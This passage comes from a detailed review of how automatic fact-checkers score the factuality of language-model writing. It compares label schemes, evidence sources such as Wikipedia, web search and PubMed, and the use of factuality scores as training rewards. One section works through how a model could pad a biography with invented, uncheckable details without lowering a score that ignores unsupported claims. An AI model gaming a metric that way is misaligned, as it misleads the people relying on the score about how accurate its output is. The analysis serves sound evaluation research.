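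When Wang, Du and colleagues repeated an ElementCheck run with the same settings, its average accuracy across supported and unsupported sentences went from 71.3% to 72.1%. A difference this small would not change a comparison between a good checker and a poor one, but it could reverse the order of two similar ones. The average can also hide changes in individual verdicts, because a sentence that gains support cancels out one that loses it.

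Old claims pose a further problem because today's web contains articles written after the claim, including professional fact-checks that give the answer. OpenFC removes search results that were published after the claim or have no clear date, and it blocks well-known fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. These filters prevent the most obvious shortcuts, but they do not recreate the web as it was on the day of the claim, because results are still ranked as they are today and a page with an old publication date may contain later edits.

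Storing the search results solves part of the problem. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore that searches once per sentence, comes with a public dataset of answers and the web results retrieved for them. Anyone can give the same results to another judge and compare the verdicts. But if a new model makes different claims, the dataset has no results for them, and the researcher has to search again.

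QuanTemp++ supplies a fixed collection of about 165,700 pieces of evidence, drawn from a wider range of sites than Wikipedia alone. Researchers can run new queries on it and expect the same results each time, but the coverage gaps return because the collection lacks anything its creators did not gather.

The web also mixes reliable and unreliable pages. VeriScore puts a government record and an anonymous blog in the same list, and the judge has only the link and title to tell them apart. BAFE partly avoids this by trying Wikipedia first, but for claims that Wikipedia did not support, it depends on whatever pages Google returns. If a checker stores its results, a reader can at least see which page a verdict relied on, even after the page has changed.

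## The case for separating unsupported claims from refuted ones

When a checker stores its search results, a reader can look up the page behind a "supported" verdict, but there may be no such page for an "unsupported" one. "Unsupported" can mean either that the search found a contradiction or that it found nothing relevant. Some researchers think losing this distinction matters as much as the choice of source. They want a separate label for claims with no relevant evidence, whether the checker searches Wikipedia or the web.

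### Nine contradictions among 320 claims

The human study behind VeriScore gives an idea of how much information can be lost when unsupported and refuted claims share a label. Song and colleagues took 320 claims from language models' answers to eight kinds of prompt, and annotators compared each claim with up to ten search results.

| Outcome | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The results support every part of the claim | 176 | 55.0% |
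| The results contradict a part | 9 | 2.8% |
| The results leave a part unaddressed | 128 | 40.0% |
| Some results support a part that others contradict | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore merges the last three rows, so 144 of the 320 claims count as "unsupported". The annotators found a clear contradiction for only 9 of them, or about 6%.

Some of the unaddressed claims were too vague for anyone to check, such as "Martha had passed away", which doesn't identify Martha. Others were specific, but there wasn't enough evidence to judge them. One was that Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab intended to create positive behaviour change. Only one of the ten results contained a hint that the lab existed, and none described that aim.

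Song and colleagues then picked 15 inconclusive claims and tried to settle them by reading the full pages and searching further. They confirmed one, the claim about Google Angular, and found weak evidence against another, which said that the chemical reactions in a battery slow down as it discharges. The other 13 stayed unsettled, two of them because they were too vague. They also checked 40 claims that VeriScore had rejected and found no direct contradictions. They concluded that VeriScore makes it hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

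### Why a checker might merge the labels anyway

Song and colleagues merged the two categories because contradictions were rare. With only 9 examples in 320, they could hardly have measured how well a judge recognises a contradiction, and almost every answer would have scored well if only contradictions counted as failures.

There is also a case for putting the burden of proof on the writer. A Wikipedia editor who removes an unsourced sentence does not have to show that it is false. A hospital that uses a language model to write leaflets could likewise require it to state only what it can source. An unsourced claim would then fail whether or not anyone has contradicted it.

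Merging the two categories also removes an incentive to write things that nobody can check. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, of which a source supports eight and contradicts two. If the score leaves out claims with insufficient evidence, the biography gets 80%. The model could add ten invented details about the person's childhood that no source mentions and still get 80%. If unsupported claims count as errors, the score falls to 40%.

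But these arguments concern how to calculate a score, and they don't require the judge to discard the distinction. A researcher can merge three labels into two at any time but can't undo the merge. Song and colleagues' own tests show that three labels may even help the judge. They gave four language models the 320 claims, once with two labels and once with three, then merged the three into two to compare the results. Mixtral, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 matched the annotators slightly less well with three labels, but GPT-4o improved from 81.3 to 84.1 out of 100, the best result in the test. Song and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o use three labels when it produced training data for their own judge, and merged the labels only afterwards.

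Contradictions are not always rare. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators labelled about 1,900 claims and found 48.6% supported and 13.1% refuted. Of the claims they could settle, more than a fifth were refuted, compared with about one in twenty in Song and colleagues' study. Annotators in that study saw only short search extracts, which often leave out the sentence that would contradict a claim. Earlier, Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported claims against Wikipedia and found an explicit contradiction in 13 of them.

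How researchers combine annotators' votes also affects the count. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, one annotator's "supported" or "refuted" overrides the others' "not enough information", because that annotator has found a passage and the others have only failed to find one. Song and colleagues took the majority vote on claims that several people labelled. If one annotator finds a contradiction and two find nothing, the claim is refuted under the first rule and inconclusive under the second.

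The merged label may also be less reliable. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators checked VeriScore's labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

### What goes under the third label

Fact-checking research has commonly used a third label since at least 2018, when FEVER, a large collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, included "not enough information". But *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that the creators of each collection decide for themselves what evidence to attach to such claims. A judge might receive passages on an unrelated subject in one collection and passages that nearly settle the claim in another. The second task is harder, so a judge's accuracy on this label in one collection is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

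The third label can also include claims on which the evidence conflicts. Wang, Du and colleagues instruct ElementCheck's judge to use "not enough evidence" both when the results leave part of a claim unverified and when they conflict about it. Song and colleagues' "inconclusive" covers the same two cases. Only 7 of their 320 claims had evidence on both sides, so combining the cases hardly affects their totals. It would matter more for a disputed subject, where a reader would want to know that the sources disagree.

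### How LLMpedia treats silence

Language models wrote LLMpedia's encyclopedia articles from memory. Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski describe the project in two papers from 2026, *LLMPEDIA* and a shorter companion paper about its website. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on. A filter removed duplicates and links to general words such as "engineer". The process produced about a million articles, up to six links away from Bush.

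To check an article, another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, picks out up to ten claims and compares them with the evidence to reach a verdict on each. The evidence is Wikipedia's article on the subject if there is one, and otherwise web pages from sites that Saeed and Razniewski consider reliable.

The judge may label a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with it. Suppose the claim is that a school opened in 1920. If the evidence gives the opening year as 1850, the claim is refuted. If the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the correct label is "insufficient". Min and colleagues called seven claims "page-level contradiction" because a page did not mention them. Under this rule, those claims would also be labelled "insufficient".

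The judge may not always follow the rule, so Saeed and Razniewski use a program to search the explanation for each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention". If it finds one, it changes the verdict to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. The program could occasionally mislabel a real contradiction, for example if the judge explained that an article gives 1850 and does not mention 1920.

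They calculate four figures for each article. Here S, R and U are the numbers of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, and T is their total:

True rate = S/T

False rate = R/T

Unverifiable rate = U/T

Precision = S/(S + R)

The true rate is the same quantity as factual precision. Saeed and Razniewski calculate precision only over the claims that the evidence could settle, so their figure can't be compared directly with the precision that Min and colleagues or Song and colleagues report.

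### One set of verdicts, several scores

The table gives the averages for GPT-5-mini's articles. The first three rows cover subjects increasingly far from Vannevar Bush, and the last two come from a random sample of 1,000 articles.

| Articles | Subjects with usable evidence | True | False | Unverifiable | Precision on settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link away (Wikipedia) | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
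| Three links away (Wikipedia) | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| Six links away (Wikipedia) | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
| Random sample (Wikipedia) | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| Random sample, subjects not in Wikipedia (selected sites) | 71.8% | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 98.3% |

In the random sample, GPT-5-mini scores 68.4% if unverifiable claims count against it. If they are left out, the same averages give 68.4/(68.4 + 1.2), or about 98%. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, but the first score suggests that nearly a third of what the model writes is unreliable, while the second suggests that it rarely makes mistakes.

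The 98% is only an illustration, because Saeed and Razniewski calculate precision for each article and then average the results, which gives 97.1%. Their method gives an article with few settled claims as much weight as one with many. If one article has ten supported claims and another has one supported, one refuted and eight insufficient, their precisions are 100% and 50%, which average to 75%. Pooling the claims gives 11 out of 12, or 92%.

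Both scores also exclude subjects that have no Wikipedia article. Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the random sample. A checker that used Wikipedia alone and counted every claim about the remaining subjects as unsupported would report a lower true rate, about 39%.

If the judge's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts are all correct, between 68.4% and 98.8% of the claims about subjects in Wikipedia are true. The lower figure assumes that every unverifiable claim is false, and the higher one assumes that every such claim is true. Narrowing the range would require an estimate of how likely an unverifiable claim is to be false, which depends on the subject and the source. A score with two labels gives only the lower figure.

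More claims are unverifiable for subjects further from Vannevar Bush. Missing pages cannot explain this trend, because these averages include only subjects that have a Wikipedia article. Either the articles on obscure subjects contain less detail or the model invents more about those subjects, and the labels don't distinguish between them.

### How much the rule changes the result

Saeed and Razniewski warn that a judge without their rule will often treat claims the source doesn't mention as claims it contradicts. Two sets of their results suggest that the effect can be large. Both compare LLMpedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by language models at Elon Musk's company xAI, on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects, using each subject's Wikipedia article as evidence.

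| | LLMpedia, first results | LLMpedia, later results | Grokipedia, first results | Grokipedia, later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.0% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| False | 8.4% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable | 7.6% | 13.3% | 9.7% | 19.1% |
| Precision on settled claims | 89.8% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 97.3% |

Between the first and later results, the share of Grokipedia's claims judged false fell from one in five to fewer than one in fifty. LLMpedia's lead in precision shrank from 13.1 points to 1.3, and its lead in the true rate shrank from 14.0 points to 6.9. The text itself probably did not change, because LLMpedia's articles have the same average length in both sets of results and almost the same measured similarity to Wikipedia. The later results follow the rule that a source's silence never refutes a claim, and stricter use of that rule is the most likely reason for the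 drop in false claims.

A third label is therefore useful only if the judge applies it consistently. Inconsistency affects the true rate less, because a claim that moves from "refuted" to "insufficient" counts as unsupported either way. This favours two labels, but Grokipedia's true rate still rose by nine points, so the judge must also have become more willing to accept claims or have received different ones.

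When the judge keeps unsupported and refuted claims apart, the labels can show why a score changed. In one test, Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write a sheet of facts about each subject before starting the article. The true rate rose from 89.7% to 93.7%, mostly because unverifiable claims fell from 5.8% to 2.9%. In another, they let the model reason for longer before writing. The true rate fell by 4.9 points, mostly because false claims rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. With only two labels, they would have seen the score rise in the first test and fall in the second, but not that the fact sheet mainly reduced unsupported detail and the longer reasoning mainly added errors. The false rates in these tests are well above those in the later results, so the judge may still have labeled some claims false because the source didn't mention them.

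### What human reviewers made of the verdicts

People reviewed 129 of the judge's verdicts, using the same evidence. The sample had equal numbers of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, 99 of them checked against Wikipedia and 30 against the selected sites. For the Wikipedia claims, the reviewers agreed with 88% of the "supported" verdicts, 82% of the "refuted" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. For the claims checked against the selected sites, the figures were 93%, 70% and 90%. Agreement was lowest on "refuted" in both groups. Saeed and Razniewski had expected this, because people and the judge most often disagree about whether a passage contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it.

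The argument that the judge's errors largely cancel out holds only for a sample with equal numbers of each label, like the 99 Wikipedia claims, of which the reviewers counted 37 as supported and the judge counted 33. In the random sample of articles, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported and 1.2% refuted. If 12% of those "supported" verdicts are wrong, correcting them would lower the supported rate by about 8 points. Correcting the other two labels could add back only about 2, so the true rate would be closer to 62%.

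This estimate is rough because it rests on four rejected verdicts out of 33. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Agreement of 82% means the reviewers confirmed 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, but they reportedly labelled only 24 as refuted in total.

### A list of approved websites

For subjects that are not in Wikipedia, Saeed and Razniewski score 133 websites from 0 to 100. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gets 100, the Library of Congress 97, the news agency Reuters 94 and the health site WebMD 72. For each subject, the program tries to open up to three full pages, all from sites that score at least 60. It blocks social media and shopping sites, and it blocks Wikipedia so that the second check does not repeat the first.

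Such a list keeps out many of the unreliable pages that VeriScore's judge may receive, but it brings back coverage gaps, and some of its scores are crude. An unlisted site gets 70 if its address ends in .org, .edu or .gov, and 35 otherwise. An unknown pressure group with a .org address therefore qualifies, while a small-town newspaper with a .com address does not, even if it is the only publication to have covered a local politician. The program also discards pages behind a paywall, so the high scores of the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* may make little difference.

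The random sample included 433 subjects that Wikipedia lacks, and the search found no usable page for 122 of them. Saeed and Razniewski leave these 122 out of all four figures. They acknowledge that this may favour well-documented subjects, and that some subjects in LLMpedia may not exist. An invented institute would probably be among the 122, since no reliable site would have a page about it. Its LLMpedia article could contain ten false claims without raising the false rate. Even if the program found a page with a similar name, the judge could seldom refute the claims, because hardly any page states that an institute does not exist.

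### Evidence chosen by the subject's name

The program searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so its queries cannot repeat an error in the claim, as VeriScore's can. The judge can also check all ten claims against the same few pages.

Checking only the subject's own article has a drawback, because facts about a subject often appear on other pages. If LLMpedia's checker had examined the claim about Zamfir Arbore's newspaper when Min and colleagues did, it would have read only his article and called the claim unverifiable. The 30.5% counted as unverifiable includes both such retrieval misses and claims that Wikipedia does not cover.

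The companion paper gives an example in which claims were unverifiable mostly because of the choice of evidence. GPT-5-mini wrote an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society for language processing. When the judge checked the article's ten claims against Wikipedia, it found four supported, none refuted and six unverifiable. When it read pages from the selected sites instead, five of the six became supported. The true rate rose from 40% to 90%, while precision on settled claims stayed at 100%. A separate search for each claim might have settled the last one, or might have found nothing because the model had made that claim up.

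## How much verdicts change when the source changes

For the article on the computational linguistics meeting, five of ten verdicts changed when the judge read selected websites instead of Wikipedia. One article can't show how common such changes are. Measuring that requires changing the source while keeping the claims and the judge the same, as Amatya and colleagues did with biographies.

### The same biographies checked twice

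A retest of five training methods used each one to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The original model and the five trained copies then wrote biographies, which VeriScore checked by web search.

For the second check, Amatya and colleagues used only the subject's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They split the article into 25-word windows and ranked these with BM25, a formula that scores passages higher when they share rare words with the claim. The same judge then ruled on the same claims. The comparison covers 489 prompts that every model had answered and whose subjects had an article.

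For the untrained model, web search supported an average of 12.0 claims per biography, and the Wikipedia article supported 5.5. Average precision was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with the Wikipedia article. The two checks gave the same verdict on 72.9% of the claims.

These totals are enough to estimate which verdicts changed. Let T be the number of claims per biography (about 27.6), W the number that web search supports, E the number that the encyclopedia article supports, and B the number that both support. The checks disagree on W − B claims that only web search supports and E − B that only the article supports, so:

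W + E − 2B = (1 − 0.729) × T

12.0 + 5.5 − 2B ≈ 7.5, which gives B ≈ 5.0

The rest of the table is filled in by subtraction. Except for the totals for supported claims, its entries are calculated from rounded averages and are not published counts.

| Claims per biography | Article supports | Article does not support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search supports | 5.0 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Web search does not support | 0.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
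| Total | 5.5 | 22.1 | 27.6 |

By this estimate, the article supports 5.0 of the 12.0 claims that web search supports, which matches the two fifths that Amatya and colleagues report. They also found that web search supported nearly all of the claims that Wikipedia supported. In about 14 of every 15 disagreements, only web search supported the claim.

The two checks agreed on 72.9% of claims, mostly because more than half of all claims failed both. If each check had accepted claims at random at its actual rate, the two would still have agreed on about 54%. Among claims that at least one check accepted, they agreed on only 40%.

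The drop in precision is about the same whether one pools all the claims or gives every biography equal weight. Pooling the claims gives a precision of about 43% with web search and 20% with Wikipedia. Both figures are higher than the published ones, which weight biographies equally, because biographies with more claims tended to have higher precision.

### A different order of models

The change of source also affected which training methods appeared to work.

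| Model | Claims per biography | Precision with web search | Same verdict from both sources | Precision with Wikipedia, compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 27.6 | 35.1% | 72.9% | – |
| FLAME | 23.6 | 33.8% | 72.9% | Higher |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.4% | 73.4% | Not higher |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 76.0% | Significantly lower |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 75.2% | Significantly higher |
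| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.5% | 84.1% | Higher, with very few claims |

FAITH had the highest precision with both sources, but only because training had reduced its biographies to about three words. With web search, none of the other four methods beat the untrained model. With Wikipedia, FLAME and FactGRPO did, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. KnowRL was less precise than the untrained model with both sources. A researcher who used only Wikipedia could have reported that FactGRPO makes biographies more accurate, while one who used only web search would have found no gain in precision.

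Irrelevant claims may partly explain the new ranking. When prompted about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model produced a statement that it had no information about him, followed by a description of what garden designers do. Web search supports such general claims, but an article about Suarez is unlikely to contain them. In a separate test, Amatya and colleagues kept web search as the source and gave no credit for claims that a language model classified as irrelevant to the prompt. FLAME (29.4%) and FactGRPO (30.1%) again moved ahead of the untrained model (28.3%). Checking claims against the subject's own article may therefore partly test whether they are relevant.

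Irrelevance can't account for most of the lost support, though. The filter removed about 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies, but 7.0 claims per biography had support only from web search.

### What else changed with the source

Amatya and colleagues changed the date of the text and the search method along with the source. One setup used short windows, ranked by keywords, from the 2023 text of one article, and the other used a commercial search engine's results from the current web. Any of these differences could have caused a claim to lose its support, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

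The date probably matters least. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, so few of its claims can be about later events, although editors may have since added older facts to the articles. The short windows could matter more. If an article names a film in one sentence and gives its release date in the next, a window of 25 words may contain the date without the title.

Another of their tests suggests that searching only one article mattered. They compared a published FactAlign model with the model it was trained from, using 190 prompts on many subjects and a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. The FactAlign model scored 2.68 points higher with web search and 3.13 points higher with an index of all of Wikipedia from December 2021. So an older copy of Wikipedia led to the same conclusion as the web when the checker could search all of it.

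The difference of about half a point between those results is too small to interpret, because a single model's score changed by 1.5 points when Amatya and colleagues evaluated it twice on 64 prompts. The test used different prompts and a different score from the biography comparison, and it doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed.

### From one page to the whole internet

An earlier study, *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), used human judges to separate some of these steps. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro wrote biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and two native speakers of each language judged the claims.

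The annotators first compared the subject's own page with the whole Wikipedia in that language. Using the whole encyclopedia raised precision by 1.8 to 4.0 points, depending on the language and model. This difference is the precision lost by using only the subject's page when a person, rather than a keyword search, looks for the evidence.

For a smaller set of 32 biographies per language, the annotators also checked claims against the whole internet. Vu and colleagues then had Gemini Pro judge the same claims, first with eight passages from the subject's Wikipedia page and then with Google, using queries it wrote itself. The table gives factual precision.

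| Language and writer | Person, one Wikipedia page | Person, internet | Gemini Pro, one Wikipedia page | Gemini Pro, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Gemini Pro | 75.3% | 82.9% | 63.3% | 81.5% |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 90.3% |
| Arabic, Gemini Pro | 60.9% | 69.2% | 56.4% | 72.3% |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 81.9% | 90.5% | 73.7% | 87.7% |
| Bengali, Gemini Pro | 57.8% | 82.0% | 43.8% | 75.6% |
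| Bengali, GPT-4 | 61.2% | 97.5% | 53.0% | 88.0% |

In Spanish and Arabic, the share of claims that human readers found support for was 8 to 9 percentage points lower on the Wikipedia page than on the internet. For the automatic judge, the share fell by 14 to 18 points. Roughly half of that drop therefore had a cause other than missing information, such as poor retrieval or a misreading of the page. The same may be true of the 21-point drop that Amatya and colleagues found in English, where Wikipedia is larger than in Spanish or Arabic.

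In Bengali, missing information was the main problem. Even a careful reader lost 24 points on Gemini's biographies and 36 on GPT-4's. Vu and colleagues found that English Wikipedia was a better source than Bengali Wikipedia for every group of people they tested, including local figures. Spanish Wikipedia was better than English Wikipedia for well-known local people, but worse for obscure foreigners.

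The choice of source also changes the study's estimate of GPT-4's accuracy. Checking claims against Wikipedia made GPT-4 seem much less accurate in Bengali (61.2%) than in Spanish (88.4%), but checking them against the internet gave nearly equal figures, 97.5% in Bengali and 97.3% in Spanish.

The choice of source can also change how models compare. GPT-4's lead over Gemini hardly changed with the source in Spanish and Arabic, but in Bengali it was 3.4 points with Wikipedia and 15.5 with the internet. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote more true claims than Gemini that were missing from the Bengali Wikipedia pages.

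Some of the extra claims supported with Google were false. When the automatic judge checked Gemini's Arabic biographies with Google instead of Wikipedia, the share of all claims it wrongly rejected fell from 17.7% to 8.5%, but the share it wrongly accepted rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. By these figures, it accepted about 15% of the false claims with Wikipedia and 37% with Google. Overall accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. In Bengali, where Wikipedia had caused far more wrong rejections, accuracy on Gemini's biographies rose from 60.6% to 86.8%.

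If the same thing happened in English, some of the 7.0 claims per biography that only web search supported could be false. This was probably uncommon, since Amatya and colleagues' human audit confirmed nearly all of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts.

Vu and colleagues tried two other ways of giving the judge more evidence. Raising the number of Wikipedia passages from 8 to 20 increased accuracy by 2 to 11 points without changing the source. They also gave the judge background material that GPT-4 had written about each claim, along with the Wikipedia passages. In Spanish, this worked slightly better than Google, reaching 84.6% accuracy on Gemini's biographies and 91.9% on GPT-4's own. In Bengali, it worked much worse than Google. Nobody had checked GPT-4's material, and when GPT-4 also wrote the biography, it could make the same mistake in both the claim and the evidence.

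The samples were small, with 32 biographies in each language. Zhao and colleagues' later comparison in English points the same way, however.

### Health claims and three sources

Biographies might be unusual because so much material about minor figures is missing from Wikipedia. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) instead tested claims about medicine and health, using 20.6 million PubMed abstracts, the 6.6 million articles in English Wikipedia as of May 2023, and Google as sources.

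For PubMed and Wikipedia, a program retrieved ten documents and picked the ten sentences closest to the claim. For Google, it used the top ten snippets. The same small language model, which had not been trained on these collections, then chose between "supported" and "refuted". Vladika and Matthes had removed all claims that experts had labelled as lacking enough information, partly because the collections defined that label differently.

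The measure of success was an F₁ score for supported claims, which combines the share of "supported" verdicts that were correct with the share of truly supported claims that the judge recognised. The table gives this score for searches by meaning rather than by keyword. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the published results, show the share of refuted claims that the judge recognised.

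| Collection | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Evidence supplied with the collection | Calling every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (research findings) | 76.8 (45%) | 75.4 (27%) | 82.7 (43%) | 82.8 (52%) | 79.4 (0%) |
| PubMedQA (research findings) | 74.5 (31%) | 73.2 (40%) | 78.5 (22%) | 77.3 (55%) | 76.6 (0%) |
| HealthFC (everyday health) | 72.0 (18%) | 76.5 (20%) | 74.5 (9%) | 81.9 (67%) | 76.4 (0%) |
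| CoVert (claims from Twitter) | 76.2 (26%) | 82.5 (29%) | 72.3 (36%) | 83.4 (38%) | 85.7 (0%) |

The scores fit Vladika and Matthes' conclusion that PubMed suits technical claims and Wikipedia suits popular ones, but the first two differences are under two points. Most claims in every collection were true, so a program that labelled every claim true would have matched or beaten most of these results.

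The effect of the source is clearer for refuted claims. The judge recognised about 67% of the refuted HealthFC claims when it was given the evidence that medical experts had used, but 20% or fewer when it was given material from any of the three sources. The judge was the same, so the difference came from the sentences it received.

Changing the search method could also change which source scored higher. On the Twitter claims, PubMed scored 79.5 and Wikipedia 75.2 with keyword search, but Wikipedia scored more than six points higher than PubMed when the program searched by meaning. The pattern was the opposite on PubMedQA, where Wikipedia scored higher with keyword search and PubMed scored higher with search by meaning. This is a reason for caution about Amatya and colleagues' result, because they used keyword search for Wikipedia and a commercial search engine for the web.

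Google's high scores on the two research collections should also be treated with caution. Vladika and Matthes call them an artefact, and note that snippets often give a website's own verdict on the claim rather than evidence. The claims in both collections also came from published abstracts, so Google could probably find the paper behind a claim. It could not do this for a claim that nobody had studied yet.

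Some verdicts in this study reversed from supported to refuted when the source changed. One false claim was that regular vitamin C prevents colds. Wikipedia cited a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical trials) which found that it does not, and the judge refuted the claim. The PubMed sentence said that vitamin C affects how long colds last and how severe they are. It did not address prevention, but the judge took it as support. The judge had only two labels, so it could not answer "insufficient evidence".

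The omitted claims could matter a lot. Wang, Qiu and colleagues included them when they tested their small model on HealthFC, and the model did worse with web search than without it.

### One source with changing evidence

A checker can get different evidence from the same source at different times. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, measured this for Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit posts and comments. They submitted the same 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart, so the site had little time to change.

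Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts in 41.8% of cases for questions from large communities and 24.6% for those from small communities. For large communities, the answers were almost identical 89.6% of the time when the posts were the same, but only once in 8,657 pairs when the posts differed. Nearly all the variation therefore came from retrieval, not from the model that wrote the answer.

Reddit Answers writes answers and does not check claims, so these rates can't be applied directly to a checker. But a checker whose retriever is equally unstable could give different verdicts on the same claim from the same source. An experiment that changes the source should therefore run the checker twice on each source, to measure how much verdicts change when the source stays the same.

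Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the comments that Reddit Answers credits for a claim support it. They used two automatic methods, and both found claims with no basis in the credited comments. The methods disagreed so much, however, that the researchers do not treat either rate of unsupported claims as precise. An unsupported claim might still have support elsewhere in the thread or on the wider web, so "unsupported" means only that the answer credits the wrong comments or has no basis for the claim.

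The retrieved comments were also a skewed sample of Reddit. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of the comments in the threads but only 0.53% of those Reddit Answers selected. A judge that read only the selected comments would rarely see an unpopular objection.

Systems that search the web can draw on different parts of it. Goyal and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available. Of the 4,932 citations in their answers, 18 were to Reddit, and many more were to health services and government sites. For a claim about what a treatment feels like from week to week, Reddit Answers and a general web search could therefore give a judge almost entirely different evidence.

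### Scores as training rewards

The choice of source also matters when developers use a factuality score to train a model. FactGRPO's reward is mainly S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. This is almost the same as factual precision (S/T). The released version gives little or no weight to the extra terms for detail and relevance.

With web search as the source, the untrained model's average biography receives a reward of 12.0/28.6, or 0.420. Adding a true detail that only web search supports would raise the reward to 13.0/29.6, or 0.439. With the Wikipedia article as the source, adding the same detail would lower the reward from 0.192 to 0.186, as would adding an invented detail.

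A lower score does not necessarily change what a model learns, because many training methods only compare answers with each other. FLAME ranks answers to the same question by precision, and FactAlign marks an answer as good if it scores above the model's average. If checking against Wikipedia lowered every score by 20 points, both methods would still favor the same answers.

But the drop in score differs between answers. Suppose two biographies contain ten claims each. Web search supports eight claims in the first and seven in the second, while the Wikipedia article supports three in the first and five in the second. Training on the web scores would favour the first biography, and training on the Wikipedia scores the second. FLAME builds its pairs before training starts, so any preference caused by a gap in the source stays in the data throughout training.

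A reward can also fail if the checker cannot find the right part of its source. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL's search by page title gave no useful signal on open-ended prompts, because a question is not a page title.

The methods' rewards often disagreed when each was used to score every model's answers. Under FLAME's reward, the untrained model's answers even scored higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. The rewards differ in form as well as in knowledge source, so their disagreement can't be attributed to the source alone.

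The form of the reward alone can affect how much a model hallucinates. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares two rewards that both depend on retrieved evidence. A binary reward cut the hallucination rate in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a continuous reward based on VeriScore cut it to 51.7%.

To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would have to train the same model twice with the same reward, once against Wikipedia and once against the web, and test both versions against both sources. Amatya and colleagues changed the source only in testing. Their FactGRPO run also covered about a tenth of the published training, and its reward hardly rose, so FactGRPO's gain against Wikipedia may have come from its earlier training on supervised examples.

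## Why checkers miss evidence that exists

Web search supported about seven claims per biography that the subject's Wikipedia article did not, which suggests that a larger source could reduce false "unsupported" verdicts. More searching in the same source might also reduce them. Both remedies only bring the judge more evidence, so neither will help if the right passage is already in the evidence packet and the judge misreads it.

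Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by checking the same 293 claims against very small and very large sources. They saved every evidence packet and every reply from the judge so they could trace where each verdict went wrong.

### The same claims in small and full stores

The claims come from three public collections. FEVER contains claims derived from Wikipedia, each labelled supported, refuted or "not enough information". The supported and refuted claims come with the sentences that support or refute them. FEVER 2.0 adds claims that people wrote to cause errors in checking software. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims. Its annotators wrote questions about each claim, answered them from web pages, and could use a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

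For the small stores, Pavlíček and colleagues kept only the evidence the annotators had used. The full stores were FEVER's copy of Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, a separate archive of web pages for each claim.

| Collection | Claims | Small store | Full store | Accuracy, small store | Accuracy, full store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 100 | 46 passages | 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia | 81.0% | 62.0% |
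| FEVER 2.0 | 93 | 52 passages | The same 20.8 million passages | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 100 | 1 to 10 questions and answers per claim | 55.0 million passages from archived web pages | 65.0% | 36.0% |

The rest of the procedure stayed the same. A program searched the store by keyword and by meaning, merged the two rankings and kept up to 40 candidate passages. A small model then re-ranked these, and up to eight went to the judge, Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

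Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the store grew. The AVeriTeC figures look especially poor because two thirds of the dataset's claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. But if accuracy is averaged over the four labels, that program would score only 25%, compared with 57.6% for the judge using the small stores.

Pavlíček and colleagues used all 293 claims while developing their system, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to new claims. The traces are more informative because they show what the judge was given when it reached a wrong verdict.

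### Complete evidence, but no verdict

The small stores make retrieval easy. Of the 228 claims with annotated evidence, 226 had a complete set of that evidence in the packet, but 56 of those 226 still got a wrong verdict.

The most common error was to answer "not enough information" about a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of these cases the packet contained all the evidence the annotators had relied on.

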